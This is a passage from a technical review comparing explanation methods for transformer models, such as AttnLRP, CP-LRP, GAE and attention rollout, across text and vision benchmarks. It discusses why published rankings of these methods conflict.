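In the vision column, CP-LRP with the ε-rule is slightly behind GAE, but CP-LRP with the γ-rule is far ahead of GAE and also beats KernelSHAP, which scored 4.71. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by hiding many random groups of patches. Achtibat and colleagues ran it only on the vision transformer because it requires too much computation on large language models.

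For the question-answering models, AttnLRP's lead also shrinks or disappears when the measure is the overlap between all positive scores and the position of the answer. On Mixtral, AtMan had the best overlap at 0.83, compared with 0.72 for AttnLRP and 0.40 for GAE. GAE usually found the answer but also gave positive scores to much of the surrounding text.

### The 2025 grammar test

Arras and colleagues compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with ALTI-Logit, which follows the signed contributions of attention layers to the logit. The task was to find the subject that determines whether a verb is singular or plural. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

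| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Size of gradient | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | not applicable | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | not applicable | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
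| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit ranked first on GPT-2, and AttnLRP ranked first on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the models consist of similar parts. One clue is that in their printed examples for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave a high score to the start-of-text marker as well as to the subject. If the marker ranks in the top two, only one of those places is left for the subject.

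Whether CP-LRP or AttnLRP scores higher also depends on the model family. AttnLRP scored higher on Llama and BERT. The gated layers could explain its lead on Llama, but BERT has none.

Which method scores best on GPT-2 depends on the measure. When Arras and colleagues measured the share of positive relevance on the subject, CP-LRP scored slightly higher than ALTI-Logit on both GPT-2 models (0.367 to 0.342 on the small one).

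Gradient magnitude is unsigned and its values don't sum to the logit, yet it tied with AttnLRP on BERT-base. It was close to random on Llama, so testing only on BERT-base would have made it look like one of the best methods.

Two members of the team, Lapuschkin and Samek, also worked on AttnLRP. They had no obvious reason to favour ALTI-Logit, so ALTI-Logit's win on GPT-2 is more credible than AttnLRP's win on Llama. The team left rollout out of the comparison, partly because decomposition methods had already outperformed it in earlier papers.

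### New results on vision transformers in 2026

In July 2026, Buratti and colleagues compared GradSkip with ten other methods. The table shows results for ViT-Base on 5,000 ImageNet images. In the first two tests, removed pixels were replaced by the mean colour. MUTEX and TIS mask the image in many ways and record the output.

| Method | Insertion–deletion (higher is better) | Sign violations (lower is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) | Billions of operations per map |
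|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.868 | 69 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.861 | 1,003 |
| TIS | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.823 | 17,809 |
| LRP with positional relevance | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.614 | 68 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.768 | 378 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.484 | 67 |
| CP-LRP | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.582 | 67 |

GradSkip comes close to the masking methods or beats them, with a small fraction of the computation. It also scored highest on SegFormer, a transformer that labels every pixel of an image. The overlap between its maps and the labelled regions was 0.371, compared with 0.241 for MUTEX, 0.163 for AttnLRP and 0.147 for Transformer Attribution.

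GradSkip's lead on the removal test depends heavily on one setting, the threshold below which it ignores an attention head's gradient score. At the four values that Buratti and colleagues tried and rejected, it scored between 0.32 and 0.38, behind both MUTEX and TIS. The scores for the chosen value are identical to those in the main comparison, which suggests they picked it using the same images. They also tuned the competing methods, but GradSkip's lead of 0.02 is small compared with the effect of this setting.

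The low scores for LRP are harder to explain. In 2024, AttnLRP scored more than twice as high as any attention-based method on a vision transformer, but here it only ties with Transformer Attribution on the removal test and comes last on the pointing game.

A benchmark published in August 2026 gives a second measurement. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight image networks and had no method of their own to promote. Rollout and AttnLRP were applicable only to ViT-B/16. These are some of the results for that model, based on 1,000 images:

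| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Sensitivity to small changes in the image (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.939 |
| LIME | 0.87 | 1.677 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.699 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.926 |
| Gradient × input | 0.64 | 3.291 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.090 |
| Random | about 0.61 | not tested |

LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for many masked copies of the image, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies.

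AttnLRP located the object in 83% of images here, against 48% in the July comparison. The two tests used different images and boxes, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If the boxes were of similar size, 48% would be worse than chance. Implementation differences are a more likely cause. For example, using the ε-rule instead of the γ-rule makes the maps noisier, and noise can easily move the highest pixel off the object. The August result does not properly test signed scores either, because Nishankar and colleagues discarded the signs.

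Rollout's maps were much more stable than AttnLRP's and slightly faster to compute, at 41 milliseconds per image against 57.

The benchmark did not show which method is more faithful. On faithfulness correlation, which compares scores with the effects of removing random groups of pixels, every method scored between −0.072 and 0.085 on every network. A statistical test found no difference between the methods (p = 0.57). On a second measure, which removes pixels in steps, rollout had the lowest score of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16, at −0.120, and AttnLRP scored −0.025. The best method, which is based on random masks, scored only 0.089.

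Rankings also varied widely between networks. For the methods that ran on all eight networks, the average rank correlation between pairs of networks on the pointing game was 0.35. Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which replaces softmax attention with a simpler form. Results for ViT-Base are therefore a poor guide to newer vision transformers, even for methods that run on both.

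### Signed and unsigned scores on GPT-2

Chen and colleagues compared UNPACK with three older methods on 300 sentences from a large text collection. They set token embeddings to zero in order of relevance and recorded the probability of the next token.

| Method | Signed? | Area between the curves | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | yes | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | no | 0.084 | 99% |
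| AttnLRP | yes | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | yes | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random | not applicable | −0.001 | 49% |

Information Flow Routes scored within 0.001 of the winner and beat both LRP methods, although its scores have no sign. Ordinary text may contain few words that make the next word much less likely. If so, a method loses little by ignoring signs, and the test mostly measures whether the method finds the important tokens.

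AttnLRP also outperformed CP-LRP on GPT-2 Small, although CP-LRP had done better on the same model in the 2025 grammar test. The removal test measures how well a method ranks all tokens, while the grammar test checks only the position of the subject, so a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

Signs matter more in the experiment with the sentences about Alice and Bob, where some attention heads copy a name and others suppress a repeated one. To compare methods whose scores have different scales, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the benefit of copying each method shows as cancelled:

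E = (a − c) / (a − b)

Here a is a name's score for predicting itself when no name repeats, b is the same position's score for predicting an unrelated name, and c is the score of the second "Bob" for predicting "Bob". These scores are percentages of the total positive score. E is 0 if suppression has no effect and 1 if it cancels copying completely.

| Method | a | b | c | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
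| CP-LRP | 73.9 | 2.5 | 26.2 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | −4.3 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 1.09 |
| Information Flow Routes | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.8 | undefined |

The order of the signed methods matches the share of relevance they send through queries and keys, which is zero for CP-LRP and largest for UNPACK. This is plausible because the suppressing heads work by changing the queries of the heads that copy names, and CP-LRP can't trace that effect. But the true value of E is unknown, so a higher value isn't necessarily better.

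### Ranking internal components

A September 2026 comparison by Arora and colleagues covers a model's internal parts instead of its input tokens. They tested their learned rankings on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 task-model combinations, with models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. The rankings averaged 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, and the next entry scored 1.95. In the researchers' own runs, the lead over AttnLRP and the other methods was statistically significant.

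The benchmark replaces the activations of low-ranked components, as the method's training does, and measures how strongly the model still prefers the original answer. The full model scores 1, but a partial model can score higher if the replaced components reduced the preference for that answer. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the selected components favour the answer far more strongly than the whole model does, not that they reproduce its behaviour unusually well. Methods score better on this benchmark if they recognise components that oppose the answer, an ability that barely improves scores on most token-removal tests.

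Large sets of components also dominate the score, and a random ranking gets about 0.25. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure that gives more weight to small sets and checks only whether the model still prefers the original answer, and their method did well on this too. We can't use the result to rank token attributions, because a method may find the right components without dividing the logit correctly among the words.

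### Why the rankings conflict

The name "LRP" covers different methods in different tables:

| Comparison | Name in the table | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | LRP | only positive inputs with positive weights, propagated to the pixels |
| Chefer and colleagues | partial LRP | relevance of the attention weights in the last layer |
| Ali and colleagues | LRP (AH+LN) | CP-LRP, with ordinary gradients through activation functions |
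| Arras and colleagues | LRP | CP-LRP, with relevance passing unchanged through activation functions |
| Buratti and colleagues | AH+LN | CP-LRP |

The 1.55 from 2021 therefore does not apply to CP-LRP or AttnLRP. CP-LRP itself also differs slightly between studies. According to Arras and colleagues, the 2022 implementation applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and not to the activation functions in the feed-forward layers.

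Results for Grad-CAM also differ between papers that applied it to different parts of the model. It did worse than rollout on every measure when Chefer and colleagues applied it to the class token's attention in the last layer. Nishankar and colleagues applied it to the patch vectors entering the last block and found it the best of 13 methods at locating objects on ViT-B/16.

Authors also choose the tests for their own methods. Chefer, Ali, Achtibat, Buratti, Chen and Arora each led a team whose method came first or tied for first in most of that team's tests. This makes small leads unreliable, even if the numbers are correct.

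### Orderings that recur

The table collects the main head-to-head results. Where a paper tested several models or datasets, it counts each one.

| Claimed order | Results in favour | Results against |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP or AttnLRP ahead of rollout | Ali and colleagues: nine datasets, both tests; Achtibat and colleagues: all five tests; Nishankar and colleagues: locating objects | Nishankar and colleagues: stability |
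| GAE or Transformer Attribution ahead of rollout | Chefer and colleagues: all measures; Ali and colleagues: 15 of 18 results; Achtibat and colleagues: all five tests | Ali and colleagues: removing tokens on three datasets |
| AttnLRP ahead of gradient × input | Achtibat and colleagues: all five tests; Arras and colleagues: finding the subject in six models; Nishankar and colleagues: locating objects | Arras and colleagues: a sign measure on which random scores do about as well |
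| AttnLRP ahead of CP-LRP | Achtibat and colleagues: all five tests; Arras and colleagues: BERT and Llama; Chen and colleagues: GPT-2 Small | Arras and colleagues: GPT-2; Buratti and colleagues: pointing game |
| CP-LRP ahead of GAE or Transformer Attribution | Ali and colleagues: nine datasets, both tests | Achtibat and colleagues: four of five tests with the ε-rule; Buratti and colleagues: all three tests on ViT-Base |

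Only the first three orderings are fairly secure. You et al. also found that, on short reviews, CP-LRP predicted the effect of hiding single words in BERT better than AttnLRP did.

Some of the studies share authors, so together they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated studies would. Wolf worked on Transformer Attribution, GAE and CP-LRP, and Samek worked on the original LRP, AttnLRP and the grammar test. The evidence for AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP in the Llama family, for example, comes from two papers that share authors.

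Several tests found rollout weak in text-generating models. Besides the LLaMA 2 result, Lan and colleagues found that it did poorly on Llama 3.1-8B, and Jin and colleagues found the same on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. In vision transformers, which have no causal mask, rollout beat a random order in both the 2021 and 2024 removal tests, and in 2021 it ranked second of six on the gap between the curves.
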